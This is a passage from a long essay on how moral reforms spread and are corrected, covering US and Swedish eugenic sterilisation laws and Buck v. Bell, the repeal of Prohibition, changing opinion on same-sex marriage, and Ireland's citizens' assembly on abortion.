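The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. A supporter of sterilisation could still think that a reduction of nearly a third was worth having, and some geneticists who understood the arithmetic did. But the promise of eradication within two generations was badly wrong even on the eugenicists' own assumptions. AI could have found the error in minutes, but that might not have made much difference, because Punnett's calculation was already in print when most of the states passed their laws.

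### From Indiana to Virginia and Sweden

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, covering "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists". According to *Progress in Sterilization Legislation* (1913), each institution holding such people had to appoint two surgeons, who would decide with its chief physician whether an inmate should be able to have children. Courts struck down several early laws because they gave patients no fair hearing or applied to people in institutions but not to similar people outside. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office then drafted a model law, which Virginia's lawmakers drew on.

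| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1907 | Indiana passes the first sterilisation law |
| 1909 | Washington, California and Connecticut follow |
| 1922 | Laughlin publishes his model law |
| 1924 | Virginia passes its law |
| 1927 | The US Supreme Court upholds Virginia's law, 8–1, in *Buck v. Bell* |
| 1927–1937 | Twenty states pass sterilisation laws |
| 1942 | The Supreme Court strikes down Oklahoma's law on sterilising repeat offenders |
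| 1972 | Virginia's institutions stop sterilising patients |
| 1974 | Virginia repeals its 1924 law but keeps a provision on "hereditary forms of mental illness" |
| 1979 | California repeals its law |
| 1981 | Virginia repeals the remaining provision |

At least 32 states had a eugenic sterilisation law at some point. Lombardo cites a count of nearly 60,000 operations between 1927 and 1964, or about 1,600 a year, and *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* puts the total at almost 70,000. California accounted for about a third, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, and Virginia for more than 8,300. These counts probably miss some operations that doctors recorded as treatment for a disease.

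Imitation clearly helped the laws spread. Most of the states that legislated in the ten years after *Buck v. Bell* copied Virginia closely, and Germany's law of July 1933 has much of the same wording. Each new law became a precedent for the next, although its lawmakers had added little evidence of their own. They could instead cite the number of operations. In 1931 a British supporter told Parliament that some 5,000 operations on men in California had caused only one death. This was a reason to think the surgery was safe, but it was not evidence of whether the next generation would be healthier.

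Sweden's programme ran under democratic governments. Parliament passed a sterilisation law in 1934 and widened it in 1941 to cover medical, eugenic and social grounds. Doctors carried out about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, more than nine in ten of them on women. Many patients wanted the operation, so the total isn't comparable with the American one. A government inquiry in 2000 estimated that about 21,000 people had been sterilised by force and that officials had pressed another 6,000 into consenting. Sweden had only about seven million people, so even 21,000 amounts to a far higher rate than the American one.

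### A real challenge in Virginia, and a staged one

In 1916 police in Richmond, Virginia, arrested Willie Mallory and took her children while her husband George was away working at a sawmill. Officials declared her and two of her daughters feebleminded and sent them to the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded. Albert Priddy, the colony's superintendent, sterilised Willie and her daughter Jessie. George wrote to Priddy that "there is no law for such treatment", and Priddy threatened to have him arrested.

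Mallory found a lawyer and sued. Officials had ignored the required procedures, so the courts released his younger daughter from the Colony before Priddy could operate on her, and released the other children from a charity. A jury rejected the claim for damages after Priddy said the operations were medically necessary, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop until the law changed. Another superintendent later recalled that the suit had frightened every institution in the state. Priddy still operated in some later cases, giving "pelvic disease" as the reason.

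Priddy then wanted a law to protect him. His first bill won a single vote, and legislators laughed at it. In 1924 a new bill passed with only two votes against. Lombardo attributes its success more to Virginia's budget crisis than to popular belief in eugenics, since the governor wanted cheaper, less crowded institutions. Prestige made sterilisation respectable, but Virginia also had a financial reason to adopt it, which complicates the description of the policy as a moral fad that spread through prestige and imitation.

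Aubrey Strode, the Colony's lawyer, had drafted the bill, and he advised the Colony not to operate on anyone until the courts had upheld the law. The Colony chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old whose foster parents had arranged to commit her when she was unmarried and pregnant. The law's procedures required someone to appeal on her behalf, so her official guardian hired Irving Whitehead, a childhood friend of Strode and a former Colony director who had approved Priddy's earlier sterilisations.

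At the trial in November 1924, Strode had to show that Carrie was feebleminded and likely to pass the condition on. Seven of his eleven witnesses either had never met her or wouldn't give an opinion on her mental state. Laughlin supplied a scientific analysis without examining her, relying on a description Priddy had posted to him. A social worker testified that Carrie's seven-month-old baby, Vivian, was "not quite normal".

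Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose. Whitehead called no witnesses, and his brief on appeal was barely eight pages, against Strode's forty-four. In December 1925 he and Strode appeared together before the Colony's board and reported that the case was in "admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the Supreme Court's opinion. In a passage quoted in Gould's *Carrie Buck's Daughter*, he reasoned that a principle broad enough to justify compulsory vaccination also covers cutting the Fallopian tubes. He ended with "three generations of imbeciles are enough". But the vaccination law he had in mind punished refusal with a five-dollar fine, whereas the Colony proposed to end a woman's ability to have children. Whitehead raised this difference only in his petition for a rehearing, which also mentioned for the first time that competent doctors disputed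 the benefits of sterilisation. The Court denied the petition, and the Colony's new superintendent, John Bell, sterilised Carrie on 19 October 1927.

Lombardo later found school records in which a teacher described Carrie's lessons and behaviour as "very good". She told him that she became pregnant when her foster mother's nephew raped her. In later life she read a great deal and helped look after an elderly woman. Vivian made her school's honour roll before dying of an infection at eight. Even the Colony's doctors had never classed Carrie or her mother as imbeciles, the term for a more severe disability.

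Nobody involved in Carrie's case was trying to prove the Colony wrong, though the process looked careful. She had a guardian, a lawyer, a hearing before the Colony's board and three levels of court, over about three years. George Mallory had less money and less help, but his suit was a much better test because he wanted his family back.

Lombardo thinks an honest defence might have overturned the law, which seems possible but far from certain. The Court accepted the principle so readily that it might have upheld the law even after hearing that Carrie was healthy. The Colony could also have tried again with another patient, since its board had approved eighteen of Priddy's petitions in August 1924. An accurate diagnosis would not have made compulsory surgery fair to the other patients.

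### Why Britain refused

In July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a bill on voluntary sterilisation. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that his proposal had more safeguards than Virginia's law. The patient, a relative or guardian, the government's Board of Control and a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates would all have to agree. But Church said he personally saw the bill as a first step towards compulsory sterilisation.

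He called the bill a small-scale experiment. In principle that is a good way to test a reform, but he did not say what result would count as failure. Any effect on heredity would take a generation to appear, and by then doctors would have sterilised thousands more people.

Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and fellow Labour MP, replied that cases only appeared to be increasing because doctors had got better at finding them, and that poverty, bad nutrition and infection caused much mental deficiency. He doubted that someone with a mental age of ten could consent. He also asked why nobody proposed sterilising Europe's royal families, who carried haemophilia, which really was hereditary. Some of his other arguments were poor. He predicted that sterilised people would spread disease and threaten women and children, which reflected much the same prejudice as his opponents'. The Commons refused leave by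 167 votes to 89.

Most of the votes against came from Labour members, many of whom saw the bill as an attack on the poor. But Ellen Wilkinson, from the party's left, voted for it, along with the Conservative Anthony Eden and the independent Eleanor Rathbone, who campaigned for family allowances. Catholics were more consistent in their opposition. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930, and Sutherland (2024), in *The Catholic fight against Eugenics in Britain*, argues that the Church had been resisting both eugenics and contraception for years. Sutherland is the grandson of a Catholic doctor who took part in that resistance. The Catholic writer G. K. Chesterton had attacked the whole programme in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922). He argued that a vague word like "feeble-minded" would let officials lock up almost any awkward poor person, and the Mallory case in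 Virginia had already shown that this worry was justified.

The Commons decided after two short speeches, so more time for reflection doesn't explain Britain's refusal. Expert support grew afterwards. A British Medical Association committee was evenly divided when it reported in 1932 (The Spectator, 1932), but by February 1934 a government committee had unanimously recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation (Hansard, 1934). MPs were still pressing for it in 1937, but no government took it up (Hansard, *Voluntary sterilisation*). If Parliament had waited for the experts to reach a view before voting, it might well have passed a bill.

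Having many separate legislatures can make it easier for a reform to become law somewhere, but it can also make the reform's effects easier to judge. Campaigners in Britain had to win in the one national parliament, while those in the United States could try in 48 states. If each state had independently had only a 10% chance of passing a law, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 1 − 0.9⁴⁸, or over 99%, and the first law could then serve as a model elsewhere. The states that refused could have served as a comparison, but few people seem to have asked whether they were any worse off.

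A difference in beliefs explains more. *‘It would be very much better if they never had children’* (2021), an Oxford thesis on three official inquiries between 1903 and 1909, finds that eugenicists needed a network of experts to influence policy, but that this was not enough in a liberal political culture. They succeeded only with the commission on the feeble-minded, after persuading it that ordinary liberal principles did not apply to such people. In 1931 Catholic belief about the body and Labour's suspicion of class legislation were similar obstacles. Neither depended on what geneticists thought, so expert agreement could not easily remove them.

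Luck may also have mattered, since in 1933 the Canadian province of Manitoba rejected a sterilisation clause by one vote. The British refusal left another wrong in place. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 allowed officials to detain people in institutions, and Morgan himself recommended segregation. Although people wrongly detained can't recover the lost years, officials can release them, so detention is easier to reverse than sterilisation.

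### What eventually corrected the error

Eugenic sterilisation is a strong example for people who fear haste. Respected experts and reformers spread a conclusion before anyone had tested it properly, and the operations that followed were mostly permanent. An AI trained on the scientific and medical writing of 1925 might also have recommended sterilisation, and more persuasively than those experts and reformers did.

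But the laws lasted for decades. If time alone improved moral judgement, Virginia should have reconsidered its law long before 1972. Instead, in 1933 the Colony described sterilisation as its most important function. Even a sunset clause would probably not have helped much then, because the people who had suffered under the law would have had little say in renewing it.

Slow correction also did harm, at about 1,600 operations a year. The model of expected loss treats each decision as either reversible or irreversible, but a sterilisation law was easy to repeal and did more irreparable damage every year it stayed in force. When Virginia settled a lawsuit with former patients in 1985, it agreed to pay for publicity and a telephone line, but not for operations to restore fertility.

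The Supreme Court's 1942 decision in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* helped to end the practice by making punitive sterilisation harder to defend. Oklahoma's law covered a man who had stolen chickens and committed robbery but exempted embezzlers, and the Court found this unequal. The Court did not overturn *Buck v. Bell*. After the war, knowledge of what German doctors had done under Hitler's law also helped by discrediting eugenics as a public cause. But many programmes continued under other justifications. North Carolina, which sterilised about 7,700 people, performed most of its operations after 1945.

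The decisive change in the United States probably came when the people affected, and others like them, gained more power to object. In 1973 the family of Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, two Black girls aged fourteen and twelve, sued after a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised them. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the form with an X. The next year a federal court restricted the use of federal money for sterilisations, and the government tightened the rules on consent. The civil rights movement had made it easier for a family like the Relfs to find lawyers and an audience. The argument and the evidence were already available half a century earlier, when George Mallory made much the same complaint in 1917.

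In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, Buchanan uses eugenics to argue that ethics should study how institutions spread beliefs. In one reader's summary, societies did consider people's rights but discounted them on the word of bogus experts. Another reader, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, objects that Buchanan hasn't shown that better institutions would have prevented this. The two Virginia cases are some evidence that they could have, since one determined opponent briefly curbed sterilisation when the courts gave him a genuine hearing. But Kershnar is right that any body set up to screen expert claims could share the experts' prejudices, as the Supreme Court did in 1927.

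Correction has also been incomplete. Until 2013, Sweden required people to be sterilised before they could legally change sex. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* cites an investigation which found that doctors sterilised at least 144 women in California's prisons without proper consent between 2005 and 2012, decades after the state repealed its sterilisation law. One doctor defended the expense by comparing it with the cost of welfare for "unwanted children".

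## Prohibition and same-sex marriage in the United States: two fast changes, one reversed

Americans took decades to give up eugenic sterilisation, but they repealed Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, less than fifteen years after adopting it. The acceptance of same-sex marriage, another fast change, has so far survived. Both reforms gained constitutional force soon after public opinion moved, so speed alone can't explain why only Prohibition failed.

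### A century of campaigning and a thirteen-month finish

The harm that worried prohibitionists was real. Blocker (2006), in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, reports that annual alcohol consumption rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, to 2.6 US gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age. Cirrhosis of the liver killed about 15 in every 100,000 people each year. A man could drink his wages in a saloon, and his wife had few ways of stopping him or of supporting herself if she left.

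*From Prohibition to Regulation* describes temperance, the movement against drinking, as a mass middle-class movement by the mid-1830s, closely allied with the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights. Its supporters tried mutual help, medical treatment and sober entertainment before they decided that only a ban would work. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the movement after 1905, supported any candidate who would vote for a ban, regardless of party or drinking habits. García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, finds that no more than 15% of counties had some form of prohibition in 1900, but almost 80% had it just before the national ban.

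The last stage was much faster. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919. According to Blocker, wartime feeling played only a minor part, since most of the state victories came before the United States entered the First World War. American Heritage adds that in 1916 voters had chosen both the Congress that proposed the amendment and most of the legislatures that ratified it.

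The amendment banned making, selling or transporting "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them, so nobody who voted on it knew how strict the ban would be. Congress defined them later in 1919, in the Volstead Act, as any drink containing at least 0.5% alcohol. This surprised brewers, who had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal, and many voters, who had wanted to close the saloons but keep drinking at home.

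### What the ban did to drinking, health and crime

Nobody kept records of illegal drinking, so economists have inferred it from deaths, mental illness and crime. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, by Miron and Zwiebel, estimates that consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites the economist Clark Warburton's estimate of a smaller fall, with purchases perhaps 20% lower in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Miron's later paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), concluded that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking.

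*Legalise it* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) reports that alcohol consumption fell by 63% between 1910 and 1934. This is a poor measure of Prohibition's effect, because the figures come from sales data and 1934 was in the middle of the Great Depression. Still, most of the evidence points to a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery, so Prohibition probably did reduce drinking, contrary to popular belief. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) estimates that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%, while earlier state bans had little effect.

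The evidence on crime is more divided. In the 2016 published version of his study, García-Jimeno attributes a 15% increase in city homicide rates to enforcement of the ban. Jacks and his colleagues similarly find that homicide rates fell by 14.7% where cities legalised sales. But Owens (2014), in *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market*, finds that Prohibition raised homicides among people in their twenties and lowered them among people in their thirties, largely because there was less drunken violence. Using state-level data, Owens found no evidence that driving the trade underground made the country substantially more violent. The studies may be compatible, since gang killings could have risen in the cities while drunken killings fell elsewhere.

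Jacks and his colleagues also estimate that repeal prevented 3,418 urban deaths a year, most of them from accidents, a category that includes poisonings. But they estimate that it caused 4,493 additional infant deaths a year, possibly because more women with drinking problems drank during pregnancy. Together, these estimates imply a net increase of about 1,075 deaths a year, though the exact total is uncertain because counties that chose to stay dry differed from the others in many ways. A later study, *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, 2023), points in the same direction. Among people born in the 1930s, those whose states had allowed alcohol had a 3.3% higher death rate between 1990 and 2004.

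### Why a constitutional rule lasted less than fifteen years

Undoing a constitutional amendment requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Thirteen of the 48 states could therefore have kept Prohibition in place, but Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and specially elected state conventions had ratified it by that December.

Putting Prohibition in the Constitution protected it from ordinary majorities but did not ensure that it was enforced. Congress expected the states to do most of the enforcement and provided little money for it. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923. Federal prosecutions for Prohibition offences rose from just over 100 per million inhabitants in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925. Courts became so congested that they held "bargain days", on which offenders pleaded guilty in return for a small fine.

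García-Jimeno attributes repeal to people learning what the ban did. He separates moral views about drinking, which change slowly if at all, from beliefs about the effects of a ban, which can change quickly. He estimates that people were extremely optimistic about those effects at first, including many who disagreed about the morality of drinking. Then crime rose. Comparing votes on alcohol before and after, he finds that the anti-Prohibition share grew by about 10 percentage points in the South, 20 in the West and Midwest, and 30 in the Northeast. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller who had supported the ban, wrote that he had "slowly and reluctantly" come to believe it had increased drinking and crime.

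Blocker gives more weight to the Depression. In 1928, when speakeasies and gangsters were already notorious, voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who opposed it. Repeal came only after the economy had collapsed, when campaigners promised that legal alcohol would provide jobs and tax revenue. Federal revenue from spirits had fallen from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. (When Skeptic magazine reprinted his essay nearly twenty years later, Blocker said he remained confident in its core argument.)

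The 1928 election was a poor test of opinion about alcohol, because the economy was booming and many Protestants would not vote for Smith, a Catholic. García-Jimeno also finds that crime and opposition to the ban rose most in communities that had supported it least, as his account predicts. But many of those places were industrial cities that the Depression hit hard, so they also had the most to gain from reopening breweries. The experience of the 1920s probably weakened support for prohibition, and the Depression probably determined when that support collapsed. But two-fifths of Americans still supported national prohibition in the late 1930s.

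### An overcorrection, and perhaps a second one

Prohibition was a clear overcorrection. The evidence of harm supported closing the worst saloons, taxing spirits heavily and limiting hours of sale, but it gave much less support for treating weak beer the same as whiskey.

Going too far also made the reform less effective. Beer is bulky for the amount of alcohol it contains and so is hard to smuggle, which led bootleggers to prefer spirits. The ban therefore worked best against beer, one of the milder drinks. Beer drinking dropped steeply, while spirits regained some of the popularity they had been losing for three-quarters of a century.

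The prohibitionists were so strict because they had tried milder measures for decades, and by 1913 Americans were drinking more than before. But their failure was weak evidence for a total ban, because many of the milder measures had obvious gaps. People in dry counties, for example, could often order liquor by post. A national law could have closed that gap and still allowed beer and light wine. Blocker thinks a less restrictive law might have satisfied voters in 1933 while still controlling the most dangerous drinking.

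Repeal may have gone too far in the other direction. According to Blocker, the federal government dropped public health from its alcohol policy and considered only the economics. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* describes the 1930s to the 1960s as a period when alcohol problems were generally ignored. If the estimates of infant deaths are even roughly right, the country lost a real benefit when it repealed a bad law. Higher taxes and tighter licensing might have kept some of that benefit without the bootlegging.

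### Thirty years of opinion on same-sex marriage

In 1988, about one in ten American adults agreed that gay couples should have the right to marry, according to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025). The polling company Gallup first asked about legal recognition in 1996. The table shows the percentage in favour in selected years.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
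|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27 | – | – | – |
| 2004 | about 40 | 54 | 48 | 22 |
| 2022 | 71 | 87 | 73 | 55 |
| 2024 | 69 | 83 | 74 | 46 |
| 2025 | 68 | 88 | 76 | 41 |
| 2026 | 65 | 87 | 67 | 37 |

The 1996, 2022 and 2026 figures come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The 2004 party figures come from Lotz's *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026), and most of the 2024 party figures come from Semafor's *Support for same-sex marriage plateaus in US* (2024). The 2025 row comes from The Christian Post's *Republicans' support for same-sex marriage drops ahead of 10th anniversary of Obergefell* (2025).

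At first, the law moved against same-sex couples. In 1996 the Defense of Marriage Act defined marriage, for federal purposes, as between one man and one woman. After Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage, in 2004, many states banned it in their constitutions. In 2012, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington became the first to approve same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court struck down the federal definition in 2013, and in June 2015 it ruled 5–4 in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state must let same-sex couples marry.

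For some couples, recognition came too late. The 2013 case began when Edith Windsor had to pay $363,000 in tax on her late wife's estate because the federal government did not recognise their marriage. Jim Obergefell sued because Ohio would not name him as the surviving spouse on his husband's death certificate.

In December 2022 Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which repealed the 1996 law. Many Republican senators voted against it (Star Observer, *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*, 2026). The act requires the federal government and every state to recognise marriages that were valid where they took place. If the Supreme Court overturned *Obergefell*, a state could still stop issuing licences to same-sex couples, but it would have to recognise same-sex marriages performed elsewhere.

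The recent fall in support appears to be real. Gallup interviewed only 1,001 people in 2026, with a margin of error of four points, so a six-point drop between two polls could be partly chance. But support has fallen in each of the last three years, and a separate poll, PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026), also finds a dip in support for LGBTQ rights since 2022. The 18-point fall among Republicans is much too large to be chance, though some of it may come from people changing party, since Gallup interviews different people each year. The Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) describes independents as largely stable, but their support dropped nine points in the last year. Another poll or two should show whether that drop was chance.

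### Changed minds and new generations

New generations account for part of the long rise in support. In 2025, 79% of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 60% of those aged 55 and over. But many in the older group must have changed their minds, because all of them were already adults in 1996, when only 27% of all adults were in favour.

People aged 55 and over make up nearly two-fifths of American adults, and their support for same-sex marriage is 33 points higher than the 1996 average. By a rough calculation, their change of mind alone would account for about 12 of the 41 points by which national support had risen by 2025. The figure for this group may be slightly lower, because some of the least supportive people of 1996 have died. But the total from changed minds must be higher, since many younger adults changed their minds too. The sociologist Dawn Baunach, who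 analysed surveys from 1988 to 2006, attributed roughly two-thirds of the shift to people changing their minds and one-third to younger generations replacing older ones.

People changing their minds is better evidence for the new view than generational replacement is, though conformity may explain some of the changes. People can also change back, as many Republicans seem to have done on same-sex marriage since 2022.

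### Whether a conversation can change a mind for long

In 2014 the political scientists Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a single doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser from the Los Angeles LGBT Center could increase support for same-sex marriage for months. The claim was remarkable because brief attempts to reduce prejudice usually fail or wear off. *Science* retracted the paper in 2015, noting that LaCour had not produced the original survey data.

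David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found irregularities in the data while carrying out a follow-up study with the same organisation, according to *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016). PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports that LaCour denied wrongdoing but said he could not prove his case because the original data had been destroyed. *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May 2015, so it is not evidence about persuasion.

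The follow-up did find a lasting effect, on attitudes towards transgender people. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, invited 68,378 registered voters in the Miami area to take an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 respondents to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling, and 501 of them came to the door.

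The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter to recall a time they were judged for being different, and to consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people go through.

The researchers surveyed both groups again four times over three months. On a scale of 0 to 100, voters who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them than the comparison group, and the difference lasted all three months. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Both transgender canvassers and other canvassers were effective.

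The effect on support for a law against discrimination was less clear. In the first two follow-up surveys, the groups did not differ. The researchers suspected that many voters in the comparison group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they registered a plan to define the term and did so from the third survey on. The group that had discussed the subject was then 0.36 points more supportive, on a scale from −3 to +3. After everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws, support fell in both groups, but the gap between them was 0.40 points. At three months it was 0.30 points.

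The experiment was careful, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people invited took part, and those who answer surveys and open their doors may be unusually easy to persuade. Three months is also short compared with the decades over which opinion on marriage changed. The method might also work for a mistaken cause. An opponent of the law, for example, might ask voters to recall a time when others ignored their need for privacy. In national polls, the share of Americans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, so whatever effect the conversations had in Miami, larger influences were moving opinion the other way.

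### What tested each change

Both reforms were tried locally, but the trials of Prohibition were less informative. Dry counties had usually chosen to be dry, and many local and state laws still let people drink at home. State bans were a better test where they covered cities that had not wanted them. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) finds that these bans reduced homicides immediately but had no measurable effect after three years. Many state bans were still new when Congress proposed the amendment, so observers could see the early benefit but not how quickly it disappeared.

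State trials of same-sex marriage were closer to the eventual national policy than state trials of prohibition were. A same-sex couple who married in Massachusetts in 2004 had the same status under state law as a husband and wife, and other states could observe the results for eleven years before the policy became national. The first states to allow same-sex marriage were probably the most willing, but by 2015 courts had extended it to conservative states such as Utah.

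Personal contact also affected the two changes differently. Americans knew people who drank, but supporters of Prohibition often thought of the problem as other people's drinking, especially in immigrant saloons. García-Jimeno notes that some Southern Democrats wanted the ban to control Black people. But as more gay people came out to their families and friends, opponents of same-sex marriage increasingly had to imagine the law applied to someone they loved. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, about a third of those who had come to support same-sex marriage gave knowing a gay person as their reason.

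Opposition to Prohibition was weakest while the ban was being decided. The alliance between brewers and distillers broke down, and anti-German feeling during the First World War discredited the German-American Alliance, one of the main groups opposing a ban. Neither was related to whether a ban would work. Strong opposition came later, and included a women's organisation with hundreds of thousands of members. By contrast, opponents of same-sex marriage were well organised from the beginning and won most of the early votes, so its supporters had to answer their arguments repeatedly before it became legal nationwide in 2015.

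Once Prohibition took effect, its harms were much easier to see than its benefits. Newspapers could report a gang murder the next morning, but nobody could point to an infant who had lived because the mother did not drink. Economists estimated Prohibition's effect on infant deaths more than eighty years later. AI might have found the pattern in county records within a few years, but only after the births and deaths had occurred.

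Same-sex marriage had few visible downsides, and the people who benefited could speak up for it. By 2025 there were more than 800,000 married same-sex couples. The law also needs little enforcement, since it mostly requires officials to issue licences, whereas Prohibition required the police to stop millions of people from doing something they enjoyed. These differences help explain why one reform lasted longer, but the same advantages would also help a mistaken law survive.

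### The case that the marriage change was a mistake

Some opponents think same-sex marriage rests on a misunderstanding of what marriage is. In *What Is Marriage?*, the philosophers Sherif Girgis, Ryan Anderson and Robert George argue that marriage is a complete union of two lives, including the kind of bodily union that can produce children. They also argue that if the law treats marriage mainly as an emotional bond, couples have less reason to see it as permanent or exclusive, and children will suffer when their parents separate.

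Part of this argument can be tested. A 2024 review by the RAND Corporation found no reliable evidence that legalisation had increased divorce or reduced marriage among different-sex couples. Defenders of the older view can reply that a change in the meaning of marriage might take a generation to affect behaviour, or that easy divorce had already done most of the damage. Their claim about what marriage essentially is does not depend on divorce rates, so the review can't settle it. Religion also matters to many opponents. Only 33% of Americans who attend services every week support same-sex marriage, and in 2025 the Southern Baptist Convention voted overwhelmingly to call for overturning *Obergefell*.

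Others object to how the change happened. In his 2015 dissent in *Obergefell*, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that five judges had taken the question away from voters, and that this would make the change harder for many people to accept. Ireland legalised same-sex marriage by a national vote the same year. Republican support in the United States nevertheless rose from about a third in 2015 to 55% in 2021. It has since fallen to 37%, but it is hard to blame the ruling for a decline that began years later. Gallup connects the decline with a campaign by conservative leaders against diversity programmes.

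Support for same-sex marriage has recently begun to fall, mainly among Republicans. A critic might also call the earlier change a moral fad, and prestige probably did help it spread, through television and large employers among others. But the decline does not seem to follow any discovery about how these marriages have turned out. Republicans may be following their leaders, as some earlier converts followed fashion.

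Political efforts to reverse the change have had little success so far. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal asking it to overturn *Obergefell*. Lawmakers in at least eleven states have recently introduced bills calling for a ban, but most made little progress. Still, the eleven years since *Obergefell* are a short time to judge whether a moral change will last. Nearly ten years after the states ratified Prohibition, Americans elected a president who promised to uphold it, but it was repealed five years later.

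## Irish citizens' assemblies: moral questions considered over a few weekends

Before Ireland voted for same-sex marriage in 2015, randomly chosen citizens discussed the question with politicians at a convention. The Irish parliament has since set up citizens' assemblies in which every member except the chair is a randomly chosen citizen. An assembly gives about a hundred people time to think about a question that most voters will only read about. In 2018 voters approved a change to the abortion law after an assembly recommended one. In 2024 they rejected two changes that came out of an assembly on gender equality.

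### How an assembly works

Interviewers from the polling company RED C went door to door to recruit 99 members and 99 substitutes for the 2016–2018 assembly, a method described in a Citizens' Assembly statement. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of Members*, they worked in randomly chosen areas and had to fill quotas for age, gender and social class. They turned away volunteers and anyone who had campaigned, or planned to campaign, on the topics, but people who only held strong opinions could join.

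The assembly's members were a cross-section of people willing to take part. The assembly had to replace 53 members, 20 of whom had agreed to join but never came to a meeting. People who give up several weekends to discuss the constitution are probably more interested in politics than people who don't, and quotas for age and class do not correct for that.

Members first hear factual briefings from experts, then hear from people the law has affected and from campaigners on each side. Between sessions they talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who is supposed to share out the speaking time and keep their own opinions private. Finally, members help draft a ballot paper and vote on it. Their recommendations go to a committee of the Oireachtas. If the government and the Oireachtas agree to a constitutional change, they must put it to a referendum.

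In a few days, a citizens' assembly can give people facts and objections that they might otherwise take years to come across, but not the experience of living with the result, which Anderson thought essential to moral progress.

### Five weekends on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" and gave the mother an equal right to life (Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In practice it made abortion illegal unless the woman's life was at risk.

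Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the assembly, told a parliamentary committee that she had planned four weekends on abortion but added a fifth because the law was so complicated (Oireachtas, 2017). She said the first weekend, in November 2016, covered the history of the law and how doctors applied it. The next two covered rape, fatal foetal abnormalities, abortion in other countries and the experience of Irish women who had travelled to Britain.

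Laffoy chose speakers she thought impartial, except on ethics, where members heard a pro-life case and a pro-choice case after an introduction to ethical reasoning. At the fourth weekend, six women described their own pregnancies, which had ended in different ways, and 17 organisations from both sides presented papers and answered questions. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions, and members discussed a random sample.

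Campaigners disagreed about whether this was fair. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* quotes the Pro Life Campaign, which called the assembly a "farce" that had given up even the pretence of balance. The Coalition to Repeal the Eighth Amendment praised it as a cross-section of the electorate. Counting the groups on each side doesn't settle this, because all six women felt that the amendment had affected their decisions, and on the pro-life view each pregnancy involved another person, who could not testify. The pro-life organisations could argue on that person's behalf, but an argument may move people less than a personal story.

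The members voted in secret at the fifth weekend, in April 2017. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) lists the results.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should the constitution keep the article in full? | No, by 79 to 12 |
| Should it replace or amend the article, or simply delete it? | Replace or amend, by 50 to 39 |
| Should the new text leave the law on abortion to the Oireachtas? | Yes, by 51 to 38 |
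| Should abortion be lawful without restriction as to reasons? | Yes, 64% |

Of the 64%, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44% wanted 22 weeks and 8% wanted no limit. So about 31% of the members who voted chose the 12-week limit that later became law, although 64% accepted abortion on request up to at least 12 weeks.

The vote to replace the article would have been reversed if six members had changed sides. A different random draw of members could easily have made that difference, because the margin of error with 89 people voting is about ten percentage points. Members were also unequally prepared, since thirteen joined after the first weekend on abortion and nine of those missed the second as well.

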